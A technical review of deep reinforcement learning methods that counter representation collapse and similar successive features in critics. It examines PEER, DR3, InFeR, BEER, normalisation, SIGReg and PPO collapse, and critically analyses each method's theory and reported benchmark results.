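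Even a clear difference between TD3 and CURL would not show that contrastive learning caused it, because the experiments differed in other ways. TD3 trained on state vectors for a million steps and had 256 units in its last hidden layer, while CURL trained on images for 100,000 steps and had 1,024. The tasks and reward sizes also differed, and larger rewards make the bound stricter. The bound also leaves out the bonus for random actions that CURL's base agent, SAC, adds to its training target. A fairer test would compare SAC with and without the contrastive loss on the same images.

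### The PEER penalty

The idea first appeared, in different terms, in *Representation Gap in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper by He, Su and colleagues. They warned of "representation overlap", in which the value network's features grow similar to those of its target network and the network loses capacity. They called their remedy POPRO. The later paper introduces the bound and the DRD, and renames the method PEER, for Policy Evaluation with Easy Regularization on Representation.

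PEER adds the inner product of successive features to the usual TD loss:

L(θ) = TD loss + β φ(s,a;θ)·E[φ(s',a';θ')]

The constant β is 0.0005 in all the main experiments. Kumar and colleagues' DR3 penalty is similar. In He and colleagues' code, the new term takes one line:

```
PEER_loss = torch.einsum('ij,ij->i', [representation, target_representation]).mean()
```

The training loss is the TD loss plus β times the dot product of each state-action pair's features with the next pair's features, averaged over the batch.

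Gradient descent does not train the target network, so the penalty acts only on the current pair's features. Its gradient with respect to φ(s,a) is βφ(s',a';θ'), and a step of size α would change the features to

φ(s,a) − αβφ(s',a';θ')

If the current features are (1, 1) and the next ones are (1, 0), the penalty pushes the first number down and leaves the second alone. In the TD3 experiments the features come from ReLU units, so they are never negative and the inner product cannot fall below 0. The penalty can therefore only reduce the activations of units that are active for both pairs, and cannot make the two vectors point in opposite directions.

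The code does not scale the features to length 1, although the bound and the DRD measurements both use features scaled this way. A network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking its features without making them more distinct. Halving all the features and doubling the last-layer weights leaves the value estimates unchanged, as with the matrix Shared, but cuts the penalty to a quarter once the target network's features have also halved.

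Shrinking the features can also bring an agent back within the bound, because the bound depends on ‖w‖. Suppose the reward is 1, ‖w‖ is 1 and the cosine between successive features is 0.8. The bound is then 0.51 and the DRD is 0.29. If the features halve and the weights double, the bound rises to 0.89 and the DRD falls to −0.09. The features now satisfy the bound, although their directions have not changed. A lower DRD under PEER is therefore weak evidence that the features have moved apart, and the cosine alone would be a better check.

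### What the convergence theorem guarantees

He and colleagues also prove what they call a convergence guarantee. It concerns a single round of fitting, in which the network learns from n independent samples with fixed targets. The last line of the proof is

error ≤ (1+ε)²ω + C V² log N/(nε) + C'Vδ + 2βG²

The error is the mean squared difference between the fitted estimates and the exact Bellman targets. The first term depends on ω, which measures how well the network can match such targets at best. The second term shrinks with more data. In that term, V is the largest possible value, and N is the number of functions needed to approximate, to within δ, every function the network can represent. C and C' are constants, and ε is any number above 0 and up to 1.

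PEER contributes only the last term, which is 0.001G² at β = 0.0005, where G is the maximum length of a feature vector. The penalty can therefore add only a little error to one round of fitting unless the feature vectors are very long. More data does not reduce this term, and the theorem does not cover how error carries over from one round to the next.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect a benefit. Its proof uses only the fact that the inner product lies between −G² and G², so the same argument would work for a penalty of the opposite sign, which pushes successive features together.

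### Results in the grid world

In the 20-cell grid, He and colleagues compared plain DQN with DQN plus PEER over five runs of 2,000 episodes. With PEER, successive features had lower cosine similarity, the network was better at ranking cell S1 above its neighbour S2, and the agent needed fewer steps to reach the goal.

This shows that the penalty can help, but the bound cannot explain why. The only rewarded step ends the episode, so the limit on the cosine is 1.01 at every step with a successor. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so plain DQN could not have broken the bound anywhere in the grid.

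### Results with TD3

On PyBullet, He and colleagues trained each agent ten times for a million steps and averaged the last ten evaluations. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with PEER | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2731 ± 278 | 3003 ± 204 | +10% |
| HalfCheetah | 2359 ± 229 | 2494 ± 276 | +6% |
| Hopper | 1798 ± 471 | 2106 ± 164 | +17% |
| Walker2D | 1646 ± 314 | 1966 ± 58 | +19% |

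PEER's gain is about 3.2 times its standard error on Walker2D and 2.5 times on Ant, but only 1.2 times on HalfCheetah, where chance could easily explain it. PEER also made the results much more consistent across runs on Hopper and Walker2D.

The results were weaker on MuJoCo, another robot simulator. With PEER, the average return rose from 5,102 to 5,386 on Ant, from 3,163 to 3,424 on Hopper and from 3,762 to 4,223 on Walker, but barely changed on HalfCheetah (from 10,858 to 10,832). The paper reports improvements on six of seven tasks, but two of those six are ties. Of the other four, only the gain on Hopper is at least twice its standard error.

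Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced some of the same benefit as PEER. He and colleagues added it to both the value network and its target in TD3. On PyBullet, this variant scored 1,929 on Hopper and 1,901 on Walker2D, which gave it about two fifths and four fifths of PEER's gain, respectively. But it scored below plain TD3 on PyBullet's Ant task and did far worse on most MuJoCo tasks. PEER is more reliable than dropout, though some of its gain may come from regularising the critic in general.

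### Results on images

The gains were much larger on DeepMind Control, where the highest possible score is about 1,000. The table gives average scores after 100,000 and 500,000 environment steps.

| Task | CURL, 100k | With PEER, 100k | CURL, 500k | With PEER, 500k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 767 | 820 | 926 | 864 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 582 | 863 | 841 | 866 |
| Reacher Easy | 538 | 961 | 929 | 980 |
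| Cheetah Run | 299 | 499 | 518 | 732 |
| Walker Walk | 403 | 714 | 902 | 946 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 769 | 968 | 959 | 973 |

At 100,000 steps, PEER improved the average score on every task, although the gain on Finger Spin was small compared with the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 166). At 500,000 steps, plain CURL scored nearly as well as PEER on most tasks and better on Finger Spin. PEER still scored much higher only on Cheetah Run.

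He and colleagues copied the CURL scores in this table from Srinivas and colleagues instead of rerunning CURL, so small differences in software or set-up could affect the comparison. DrQ's scores give some idea of how large this effect could be. When Li and colleagues reran DrQ's official code at 100,000 steps, they got 714 on Reacher Easy and 524 on Walker Walk, compared with 601 and 612 in the original DrQ paper. Li and colleagues report interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Shifts of around 100 points could account for the difference on Finger Spin, but not for the gains of 200 to 420 points on the other tasks.

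The gains are surprisingly large. At 100,000 steps, CURL with PEER scored higher on four of the six tasks than a SAC agent that received the true state. He et al. leave the reasons for this to future work.

PEER also raised DrQ's average score at 100,000 steps. It helped TD-MPC, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, on five of six tasks. On Cheetah Run, TD-MPC's score rose from 222 to 636, but on Finger Spin it fell from 943 to 772.

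On Atari, the agents had 100,000 interactions with each of 26 games. According to the paper, PEER improved CURL on 19 games, although its table of scores shows 20. The largest gains include those on Q*bert, from 1,042 to 2,198, and Up'n Down, from 2,955 to 6,814. PEER improved DrQ on 16 games and made it worse on 10, sometimes by a lot. In Battle Zone, DrQ's score fell from 12,954 to 5,000. The baseline scores for CURL and DrQ again came from earlier papers.

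The bound assumes a target with one step of reward, so it does not apply directly to these Atari agents. CURL adds up 20 steps of reward before it uses a value estimate, and DrQ adds up 10. The Atari scores are therefore evidence that the penalty is useful in practice, but little evidence for the theory behind it.

He et al. tried six values of β on seven Atari games and found that the best value varied from game to game. At β = 0.01, 20 times the usual value, the agent failed to learn Freeway but scored higher on Kangaroo than at any other value tested. They chose these seven games because PEER with CURL had done especially well on them, so the test may understate how often a poor choice of β does harm.

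### Does the bound explain the gains?

He and colleagues attribute the improvement to the distinguishable representation property, because CURL lacked it and scores rose when PEER restored it. The TD3 results do not fit this explanation well. They report that TD3 already stayed within the bound, yet PEER improved it on all four PyBullet robots. They say the property is "more evident" with PEER, meaning that the DRD is lower. But the bound is only a threshold, so it gives no reason to think that features further below it are better.

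If the plots' axes are a fair guide, TD3 may have broken the bound on Hopper and Walker2D after all. PEER's percentage gains were largest on these two robots, which would support He and colleagues' explanation. The image-based CURL tasks suggest the opposite. Their axis extends furthest above 0 on Finger Spin, where PEER helped least, and appears to stop at 0 on Cheetah Run, where PEER raised the score by two thirds at 100,000 steps.

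The explanation is also hard to test because PEER's loss does not include the bound. The penalty applies to every pair with the same β, whether or not the pair breaks the bound. Two further experiments would help separate the possible causes. One would penalise only pairs with a positive DRD. The other would penalise the length of the features but not their similarity, to measure how much of the gain comes from shrinking them.

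### Other reasons for CURL's weakness

CURL's weak performance on Walker Walk and Cheetah Run needs explaining. After 100,000 steps, it scored 403 and 299 on these tasks, while SAC with access to the true state scored 891 and 616. On Cheetah Run, a large gap remained at 500,000 steps.

The contrastive loss may add little to what the random crops already provide. Li and colleagues tested a range of such extra losses in the same framework as CURL, training each agent ten times on six DeepMind Control tasks. No agent with a single extra loss did better overall than DrQ or RAD, which only alter the images. Of the 19 approaches with extra losses, 11 failed to beat SAC with plain random crops, and some did worse than SAC with no image changes.

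The choice of image augmentation strongly affected scores. On Cheetah Run, SAC with one kind of random crop scored 172, while RAD, which differs from that agent only in its augmentation, scored 388. That difference is about as large as PEER's gain over CURL on the same task.

Li and colleagues also searched automatically for the best mixture of six extra losses on Cheetah Run, and the search gave CURL's contrastive loss a weight of 0. On Atari, however, CURL's image augmentations made the base agent worse overall, so this explanation may hold only for the simulated robots.

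Another possibility is that learning from images goes wrong in a way that successive similarity does not capture. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) collected 15,000 transitions from random actions on Cheetah Run. They trained a critic on this fixed set until it converged, using the recorded next actions in the targets, then used it to train an actor. The best episode in the data had a return of only 10.8.

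| How the critic learned | Actor's return |
|---|---|
| Images with random shifts | 86.5 |
| Images without shifts | 9.2 |
| True state instead of images | 79.1 |
| Images, with a frozen random encoder | 43.6 |
| Images, with rescaled rewards | 38.6 |
| Images, with ten-step returns | 36.5 |

Without the shifts, the critic had a TD loss ten times lower, but its estimates matched the actual returns less well. It had fitted its own noisy early predictions instead of the rewards. Cetin and colleagues attribute this to the combination of training on the TD loss alone, an unrestricted convolutional encoder, and small, rare rewards. Changing either the encoder or the rewards improved the result, but no run in the table added another loss to the TD loss.

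CURL already addresses two of these conditions, with its contrastive loss and its crops, so this failure cannot fully explain its scores. On DeepMind Control, though, it does nothing about small rewards. (On Atari, its 20-step returns help.)

In the failing critics, the image features were 2.85 times more sensitive to small image changes than in the critics trained with shifts, while the value estimates became much less sensitive to the action. A low DRD would not reveal that loss of sensitivity, because the DRD compares only successive pairs. A-LIX, the remedy Cetin and colleagues propose, smooths the gradients reaching the image encoder. It outperformed the previous best methods on DeepMind Control and Atari without a contrastive loss, altered images or any penalty on similar features.

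## Methods that keep features apart

Updating the target network less often does not always make the features of successive state-action pairs less alike. In the DR3 paper, Kumar and colleagues tested this on a 16-by-16 grid with a fixed set of 256 transitions. Copying the weights every 10 gradient steps instead of every 5 lowered the inner products of these features, but much longer intervals raised them again. Most remedies therefore act on the features directly. Some, such as PEER, add a penalty to the loss, and others normalise activations inside the network.

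### DR3: a penalty on every successive pair

DR3 takes an existing offline method and adds the inner products of successive features to its loss:

L(θ) = loss of the offline method + c₀ Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s',a')

The full penalty in the theory behind DR3 uses the gradients of all the weights and a model of the training noise. DR3 keeps only the last layer's part, the inner product of the features. Kumar and colleagues also ran a version that models the noise. Each run took about eight days on one GPU, and this version did about as well as the simple one on four of five Atari games.

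PEER's penalty is nearly the same as DR3's, but PEER treats the next state-action pair's features as a constant. DR3 computes both feature vectors with the current weights and trains both. When Kumar and colleagues held the next pair's features constant in DR3 too, most of the benefit remained.

DR3 was tested on 17 Atari games with three datasets. Two are random samples of 1 and 5 per cent of an online DQN agent's experience, and the third contains the first 10 per cent of that experience, when the agent still played badly. The table gives the interquartile mean of the normalised scores, averaged over all of training.

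| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 | REM with DR3, next pair constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| 5% sample | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 | 67.7 |

Kumar and colleagues report that DR3 improved stability by 160 per cent for REM and 25 per cent for CQL, which matches the average of the three relative gains. REM's figure comes largely from the 1 per cent sample, where REM without DR3 hardly learned anything. Agents with DR3 still lost some of their peak score late in training, though less than agents without it.

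D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets for offline learning. In its AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL with and without DR3 for 3 million steps, with three runs each. DR3 raised the average score over six mazes from 31 to 55. In the two large mazes, plain CQL ended at about 0 and the DR3 agents at 26 and 28. In the simplest maze, CQL scored 87 without DR3 and 90 with it.

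These runs were three times as long as usual and used three times the usual learning rate, to test whether performance would deteriorate. They show that DR3 makes long training safer, but not that it beats CQL stopped at the right moment. That moment is hard to find offline, because testing the policy means running it in the environment.

The results on simulated robots are similar. When CQL was trained on a random fifth of the data from an online SAC agent, its performance on Walker2d and Ant collapsed within 1.5 million steps, and none of five settings of its own penalty prevented this. Adding DR3 kept training stable for 4 million steps. DR3 also sped up learning and raised the final performance of COG, another offline method, on two tasks in which a robot arm learns from images.

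DR3 also reduces the loss in performance when offline training continues from a network that already plays well. On the Atari game Asterix, the score fell from about 5,000 to about 2,000 with CQL alone, but only to about 4,300 with DR3 added.

### Why the rank recovers under DR3

Although DR3's loss has no term for rank, its penalty stopped srank from collapsing in CQL and DQN. To explain this, Kumar and colleagues offer only the hypothesis that cancelling the harmful part of the implicit regulariser also corrects other problems the regulariser causes.

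The matrix Shared, whose rows each have one 6 and 5s elsewhere, suggests a more concrete mechanism. A gradient step on the penalty subtracts from each row a fraction of its neighbours. The neighbours contain the part common to all the rows, so that part shrinks. The differences between the rows stay about the same size or grow slightly, because each row has its 6 where its neighbours have a 5.

Suppose this continues until the 6s become 2s and the 5s become 1s. The average inner product then falls from 110 to 6, and the largest singular value falls from 21 to 5 while the other three stay at 1. The approximate rank rises from 1 to 4 because the common direction no longer accounts for nearly all the variance.

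The DR3 penalty restores feature rank only if one shared direction was crowding out the others and the penalty does not simply shrink all the features. In REM, where the rank had not collapsed, DR3 lowered it.

The 2020 paper on falling rank also proposed a penalty that targets srank directly. CQL's median score on Atari improved by 14.1 per cent with that penalty and by 31.5 per cent with DR3. The two figures come from separate papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

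### InFeR: holding on to the initial features

Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), by Lyle and colleagues, does not compare pairs at all. It adds k extra linear outputs, g₁ to g_k, to the encoder and saves a copy of the network before training starts. The extra outputs then have to keep reproducing what they were at the start, scaled up by a constant β:

L_InFeR(θ) = E Σᵢ [gᵢ(x;θ) − β gᵢ(x;θ₀)]²

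The states x come from the replay buffer, and θ₀ stands for the initial weights. The agent adds this loss to its TD loss with a weight of 0.1. In the main experiments k is 10 and β is 100.

The extra outputs set a lower bound on the rank of the feature matrix Φ. Let H hold the output weights of the ten heads. If the heads fit their targets exactly, ΦH = βΦ₀H₀, where the subscript 0 marks initial values. The rank of ΦH cannot exceed the rank of Φ, so if the ten sets of initial outputs are linearly independent, the features must span at least ten dimensions. The features also cannot all shrink to zero, because the targets differ from state to state.

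InFeR helped most clearly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Double DQN, a DQN variant that reduces overestimation, never scored there without InFeR. With it, Double DQN overtook Rainbow without InFeR in the last 40 million of 200 million frames, even though it explored only by taking occasional random actions. Rainbow improved even more when InFeR was added.

Across all 57 Atari games, InFeR improved Rainbow on average, mostly in games where Rainbow plays far worse than a human. It slowed learning in some others, including Asteroids and James Bond. For double DQN, the average gain was slight, and only sparse-reward games improved significantly.

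Lyle and colleagues tested whether InFeR produces these results by giving the last layer useful random features or by changing how the encoder learns. If the random features were responsible, adding the outputs of a fixed random network to the learned features should work equally well. But the scores stayed at the level of plain Rainbow, so InFeR must change how the encoder learns. The test also shows that extra feature directions are not enough to raise the score.

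The second explanation is that InFeR uses capacity that the network needs to represent the values. In support of this, doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced the harm in the games where InFeR had hurt performance, and in some of them turned it into a gain.

### BEER: a penalty only above the bound

*Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues that DR3, InFeR and PEER push features apart without limit, which could make the network needlessly complex and sensitive to noise. Its method, BEER, penalises similarity only when it exceeds a bound. The paper has the same first author as the PEER paper.

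The derivation starts from the Bellman equation for successive pairs, with φ' for the expected features of the next pair:

(φ − γφ')·w = r

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖φ − γφ'‖ must be at least |r|/‖w‖. Squaring both sides and expanding gives

φ·φ' ≤ (‖φ‖² + γ²‖φ'‖² − r²/‖w‖²) / (2γ)

Dividing by the two lengths turns this into a limit B on the cosine. For features of length 1, with r = 1, ‖w‖ = 1 and γ = 0.99, B is 0.495, slightly stricter than the 0.51 from PEER's version of the bound. BEER's loss is

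L(θ) = TD loss + β max[0, cos(φ,φ') − B]

BEER treats φ' and B as constants, so the gradient passes only through φ in the cosine. Because a cosine does not depend on vector length, the network cannot lower BEER's penalty by shrinking its features, as it can with PEER's.

However, the penalty has no effect on a step without reward. When r = 0, B is (‖φ‖² + γ²‖φ'‖²) / (2γ‖φ‖‖φ'‖), which is always at least 1, so the cosine cannot exceed it.

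This makes the results in the 20-cell grid puzzling. He and colleagues report that, over 20 runs, BEER had a higher feature rank, a lower value error and a shorter path to the goal than DQN and InFeR. But no step in that grid can break the bound, so the penalty should be zero everywhere. The code may apply the penalty to the rewarded final step, which has no successor, but the Bellman equation does not justify doing so.

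In Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing task, BEER had a lower feature rank than the other two agents and a lower value error late in training. The BEER paper interprets the opposite results in the two tasks as a sign that the method adapts the rank to the problem. But the penalty can only push successive features apart, so it could lower the rank below DQN's at most indirectly. Feature rank is also computed with a fixed cutoff, so shorter feature vectors could lower it.

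The main test used robots from DeepMind Control, with ten runs per agent and task.

| Agent | Average over 12 hard tasks | Average over 9 easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BEER | 535.8 | 924.4 |
| SAC | 335.0 | 915.2 |
| InFeR | 272.2 | 888.9 |
| TD3 | 265.4 | 911.0 |
| DR3 | 223.3 | 879.3 |

BEER had the highest score on all 12 hard tasks. These are peak scores, because He and colleagues evaluated each run every 10,000 steps for a million steps and kept its best result. An agent that learns well and then collapses can still score highly, which makes these scores a weak test of a remedy for collapse. The baselines did not include PEER.

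A more serious gap is that the table omits BEER's base agent without the penalty. That agent is a plain deterministic actor-critic with one critic, much like DDPG. The BEER paper argues that TD3 can take its place, since TD3 adds improvements to the same kind of agent. But those improvements can also hurt, as taking the lower of two estimates did on HalfCheetah.

BEER's test of its penalty weight, β, adds to the doubt. On four of the tasks, BEER averaged 604.6 at the usual β of 0.001 and 603.4 with a penalty ten times weaker, while TD3 averaged 384. If a much weaker penalty does just as well, most of the lead over TD3 could come from the base agent.

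BEER's largest lead over DR3 was on a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, where BEER scored 750.8, TD3 235.0 and DR3 15.0. BEER's penalty is exactly zero on this task until the agent earns its first reward, so it cannot have helped the agent find that reward.

There is some evidence that the penalty works. He and colleagues checked the bound on four tasks. BEER satisfied it in all four, while the other agents violated it in three. In the fourth, Finger Spin, all the agents satisfied it and scored about the same.

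### Normalised critics

Normalisation changes the features without adding a penalty. The three common kinds differ in what they hold fixed:

- **LayerNorm** takes one input's activations, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Every feature vector then has length √d, where d is the number of units.
- **BatchNorm** does the same for one unit across a batch of inputs. Individual vectors can still differ in length.
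- **Hyperspherical normalisation** divides each vector by its own length, which puts all of them on a sphere of radius 1.

The table shows the effect on the cosine between successive rows for two matrices. The first is Shared. In the second, one unit always outputs 10, and the rows are (10, 1, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1, 0), (10, 0, 0, 1) and (10, 0, 0, 0).

| Normalisation | Shared | One constant unit |
|---|---|---|
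| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LayerNorm | −0.33 | 0.99 |
| BatchNorm | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Hyperspherical | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LayerNorm separates the rows of Shared only because the common part is the same in every unit. BatchNorm removes a common part of any shape. Hyperspherical normalisation leaves every cosine alone, but it does rule out the kind of co-adaptation in which inner products grow because the vectors get longer. (Critics usually add a learned scale and an activation function after the normalisation, and these change the cosines again.)

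None of the three methods guarantees a high rank. For example, if all units output the same numbers, they still do after BatchNorm, and the features have rank 1.

SimbaV2, from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), applies the third kind throughout the network. It builds on Simba, an architecture with LayerNorm and residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. SimbaV2 makes five changes:

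- Intermediate features have length 1.
- The weights of each linear layer lie on a sphere too, and a learned vector rescales the layer's outputs.
- A learned weighted average of a block's input and output replaces the residual sum.
- The critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single value.
- Running statistics keep the rewards on a steady scale.

Projecting onto a sphere can make different inputs identical. The observations (1, 0) and (2, 0) both become (1, 0), so the network could not tell, for example, a slow robot from a fast one. SimbaV2 keeps such observations distinct by adding a constant coordinate before projecting. With a constant of 3, the two become (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83).

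Fixing the length of the weights serves a different purpose, which is to stop learning from slowing down as the weights grow during training. When normalisation follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller, so one step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by a hundredth as much, relative to their size. Two papers reported in 2025 that normalising the weights made CrossQ more stable and allowed more updates per environment step. Those gains could come from a steadier learning rate and need not involve feature similarity.

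### Pushing features towards a Gaussian

A more recent method, described in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026), sets a target for the whole distribution of features. It pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero with the same variance in every direction.

Moving targets are one reason to want equal variances. Suppose the features stay fixed while the targets move, so that the best last-layer weights w move too. Gradient descent reduces the error in w along a direction of variance λ at a rate of 2λ. If the best weights move at a constant speed u in that direction, the actual weights settle at a lag of u/(2λ). With two directions of variance 1, the lag is 0.5u in each. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.26u in the first and 5u in the second. For a fixed total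 variance, equal variances minimize the largest lag.

The analysis leaves out an important part of TD learning, which is that bootstrapped targets move because the network's own estimates change. It takes the movement of the targets as given.

The argument for a Gaussian feature distribution is that very long feature vectors, even rare ones, cause sudden jumps in the weights. In a small regression problem with a moving target, features with the same variances but heavier tails did occasionally make the error jump.

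The penalty, called SIGReg, comes from self-supervised learning. At every training step it does the following:

1. Choose 16 random directions and project the batch of features onto each one, which gives 16 lists of single numbers z.
2. For each list, compute the average of e^(itz) at eight frequencies t. This is the characteristic function, and it determines the shape of the distribution.
3. Penalise the difference from the Gaussian value, e^(−σ²t²/2), where σ² is the chosen variance.

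Pasand and colleagues added SIGReg to PQN and measured the area under the learning curve on 57 Atari games. SIGReg improved this measure on 51 of them, by a median of 138 per cent and a mean of 889 per cent. The mean is high partly because relative gains become very large when the baseline barely learns. For each game, they also reported the better result from two penalty strengths, which somewhat favours SIGReg. With PPO, SIGReg improved results on 68 per cent of the games, by a mean of about 25 per cent.

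Plain PQN uses LayerNorm, but its features steadily lost rank in these experiments. With SIGReg, the rank stayed high and fewer units went dormant. LayerNorm can therefore stabilize an agent that has no target network without preventing rank collapse.

Higher rank did not always help. In Freeway, SIGReg raised the rank and reduced dormancy, but PQN stopped learning. Scores also fell in Pitfall and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, and in the visually simple games Bowling and Robotank. Pasand and colleagues suggest that when the reward signal is weak, the gradient from the penalty may interfere with learning. InFeR also keeps the rank up, but it helped most where rewards are rare.

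They also compared SIGReg with other ways of shaping features, using PQN on ten Atari games.

| Method | Games improved | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 90% | 305% |
| SIGReg with a heavier-tailed Laplace target | 90% | 234% |
| Orthogonal weights | 90% | 219% |
| Equal variances only (whitening) | 90% | 144% |
| Simplicial embeddings, a sparse feature format | 70% | 17% |
| Constraint on feature length only | 60% | −1% |

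Whitening gave about half of SIGReg's average gain, so equal variances matter, and the shape of the distribution also seems to matter. Constraining only the length of the features had no effect on average. PEER is therefore less likely to work only by shrinking features. However, PQN's LayerNorm already controls feature length, and PEER's agents may respond differently.

The optimiser can have a similar effect without a penalty. Kronecker-factored optimisation, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, brought PQN's features closer to an isotropic Gaussian and improved performance on 98 per cent of the 57 games. It was much slower than SIGReg, running at 1,600 environment steps per second compared with 9,300.

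### What each method constrains

| Method | What it constrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| DR3 | Direction and length of both features in a successive pair | Pairs further apart |
| PEER | The same, but trains only the current pair | Pairs further apart |
| BEER | Direction of successive features, above the bound | Length, and every step without reward |
| InFeR | Up to ten directions, tied to the initial network | All other directions |
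| LayerNorm, hyperspherical normalisation | Length of each feature vector | Most of the direction, and the rank |
| BatchNorm | Mean and variance of each unit | Correlation between units, and the rank |
| SIGReg | Distribution of all features | The order in which features follow one another |

The last row matters for co-adaptation. Features that change slowly within each episode are nearly identical from one step to the next, but across many episodes their distribution can still be exactly Gaussian. SIGReg may reduce the similarity between successive features in practice, but its loss does not require it. DR3 has the opposite weakness, because its penalty is zero for the matrix Doubled even though rows two steps apart are identical.

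Few experiments compare these methods directly. He and colleagues ran BEER, DR3 and InFeR on the same robots, but DR3 was designed for offline data and InFeR's settings came from Atari. Both kept fixed settings across all tasks, and DR3 performed worse than TD3. Pasand and colleagues compared SIGReg with whitening, orthogonal weights and other alternatives, but not with DR3, PEER, BEER or InFeR. Neither the PEER paper nor the BEER paper includes both methods in its tables, although the papers share a first author and the methods differ mainly in whether the penalty stops at the bound.

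## Whether collapse causes poor performance

Several remedies raise both the rank of the features and the agent's score, but most also change other parts of training, so the score may improve for a reason unrelated to rank. Poor performance can also cause collapse. An agent that plays badly earns few rewards, and the resulting near-zero targets can shrink its features.

### Rank and score on Atari

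Lyle and colleagues plotted feature rank against score for Rainbow on the Atari games where it plays worse than a human. Most agents fell into two groups, with low-rank agents scoring less than half the average human score and high-rank agents tending to do better. They conclude that an agent needs a high enough feature rank to learn, but that this is not enough on its own, since the agent also has to explore and work out which actions earned a reward.

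The plot compares different games, so it is weak evidence that collapse causes poor performance. In games where rewards are rare, zero targets lower the feature rank and a good policy is also harder to find, so rank and score would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The plot also leaves out the games where Rainbow beats humans, and a low feature rank in any of those would be a counterexample.

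A single run on a version of Pong with sparser rewards is more suggestive. The agent's features collapsed early, and it learned to play only after they had recovered, as one would expect if collapse had been holding it back. But the first few rewards could also produce this order even if the recovery did not help the agent learn. They change the value network's targets as soon as they enter the replay buffer, which could restore the features, whereas the score rises only once the policy has improved.

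### How PPO agents lose their policy

PPO makes several training passes (epochs) over each batch of experience before replacing it with a new one. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They mostly measured the actor's features, so their results concern the policy network more than the value network.

The actor's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and activation function. The score collapsed in three of the games and on three of the robots. The rank therefore declined more often than the score collapsed, at least within the length of these runs. More epochs per batch made the rank fall sooner, and in some cases the rank and the score then collapsed together.

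When that happened, all the units in the actor's last hidden layer were dead. Their outputs were zero for every input, so the policy depended only on the output layer's bias terms. The agent chose almost at random, with the same action probabilities in every state.

In most environments, the rank of the critic (the value network) fell substantially only after the score had dropped and rewards had become rarer, so the critic usually did not start the collapse. In the game Phoenix, its rank was still high when the policy failed. The exception was Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, where the critic's rank collapsed before the policy's.

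PPO has a safeguard that ought to prevent sudden damage to the policy. For each action in the batch, it divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. The action's gradient becomes zero if the action turned out well and this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, or if it turned out badly and the ratio falls below 1 − ε. These limits form an approximate trust region, which should keep the new policy close to the old one.

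However, PPO applies the limits to each sample separately. Moalla et al. use a toy problem to show how this fails when the features have only one dimension. Suppose state x has the feature 1, state y has the feature 2, and two actions each start with a probability of 0.5 in both states. The same action turned out well in both, and ε is 0.2. Once the action's probability in y reaches 0.6, the gradient from y stops. The gradient from x continues until the probability in x is also 0.6, and because the two states share a feature, it raises the probability in y to 0.69. The ratio of new to old probability in y is then 1.38, above the limit of 1.2. If the two states had perpendicular features, training on x would not change the probabilities in y.

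In trained agents, too, the ratios moved furthest outside the limits around the time of the collapse. Samples from Phoenix showed no clear relation between rank and the ratios while the rank was high. Moalla and colleagues place the boundary for Atari at single-digit ranks and suggest that it may be related to the number of actions, which is at least eight in some of these games. The collapsed actors were also much worse at learning to reproduce the outputs of a random network, which would explain why they did not recover.

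They then tried several changes to training. Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) adds a penalty on how far the actor's features move during one round of updates:

L_PFO(θ) = E Σ ‖φ_θ(s) − φ_old(s)‖²

Here φ stands for the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation function, because a dead unit's output passes no gradient back. The subscript "old" marks the policy that collected the batch.

| Change | Actor's features | Score |
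|---|---|---|
| PFO | Higher rank, fewer dead units | No more collapses on Phoenix and Name This Game |
| Actor and critic share hidden layers, frequent rewards | Fewer very high and very low ranks | Better in some cases |
| Actor and critic share hidden layers, Gravitar | Rank collapsed | Collapsed |
| Adam optimiser forgets old gradients sooner | Higher rank on Atari | Better in some cases, but collapses still occurred |

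The PFO result is the strongest of these, but it does not isolate the effect of rank. PFO limits how far the features can move, which also limits how far the policy can move, and that alone might prevent a collapse in performance. The change to Adam raised the rank without reliably preventing such collapses, so a higher rank is not enough.

The effect of sharing layers between the actor and critic depended on how often the agent earned rewards. In Phoenix, sharing normally helped, but it became harmful when the experimenters hid each reward with 90 per cent probability. This is better evidence than a comparison between Phoenix and Gravitar because the game stayed the same. It fits the idea that sparse rewards damage the critic's features, which the actor also uses when they share layers.

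### A correlation that depends on the settings

Gulcehre and colleagues tested the link between srank and score on offline data from Atari, DeepMind Lab and bsuite (a set of small diagnostic tasks). On Atari, with one offline algorithm, a batch size of 32 and a limited range of learning rates, agents with a higher srank at the end of training tended to score higher. The relationship disappeared when the comparison included other algorithms and a wider range of settings.

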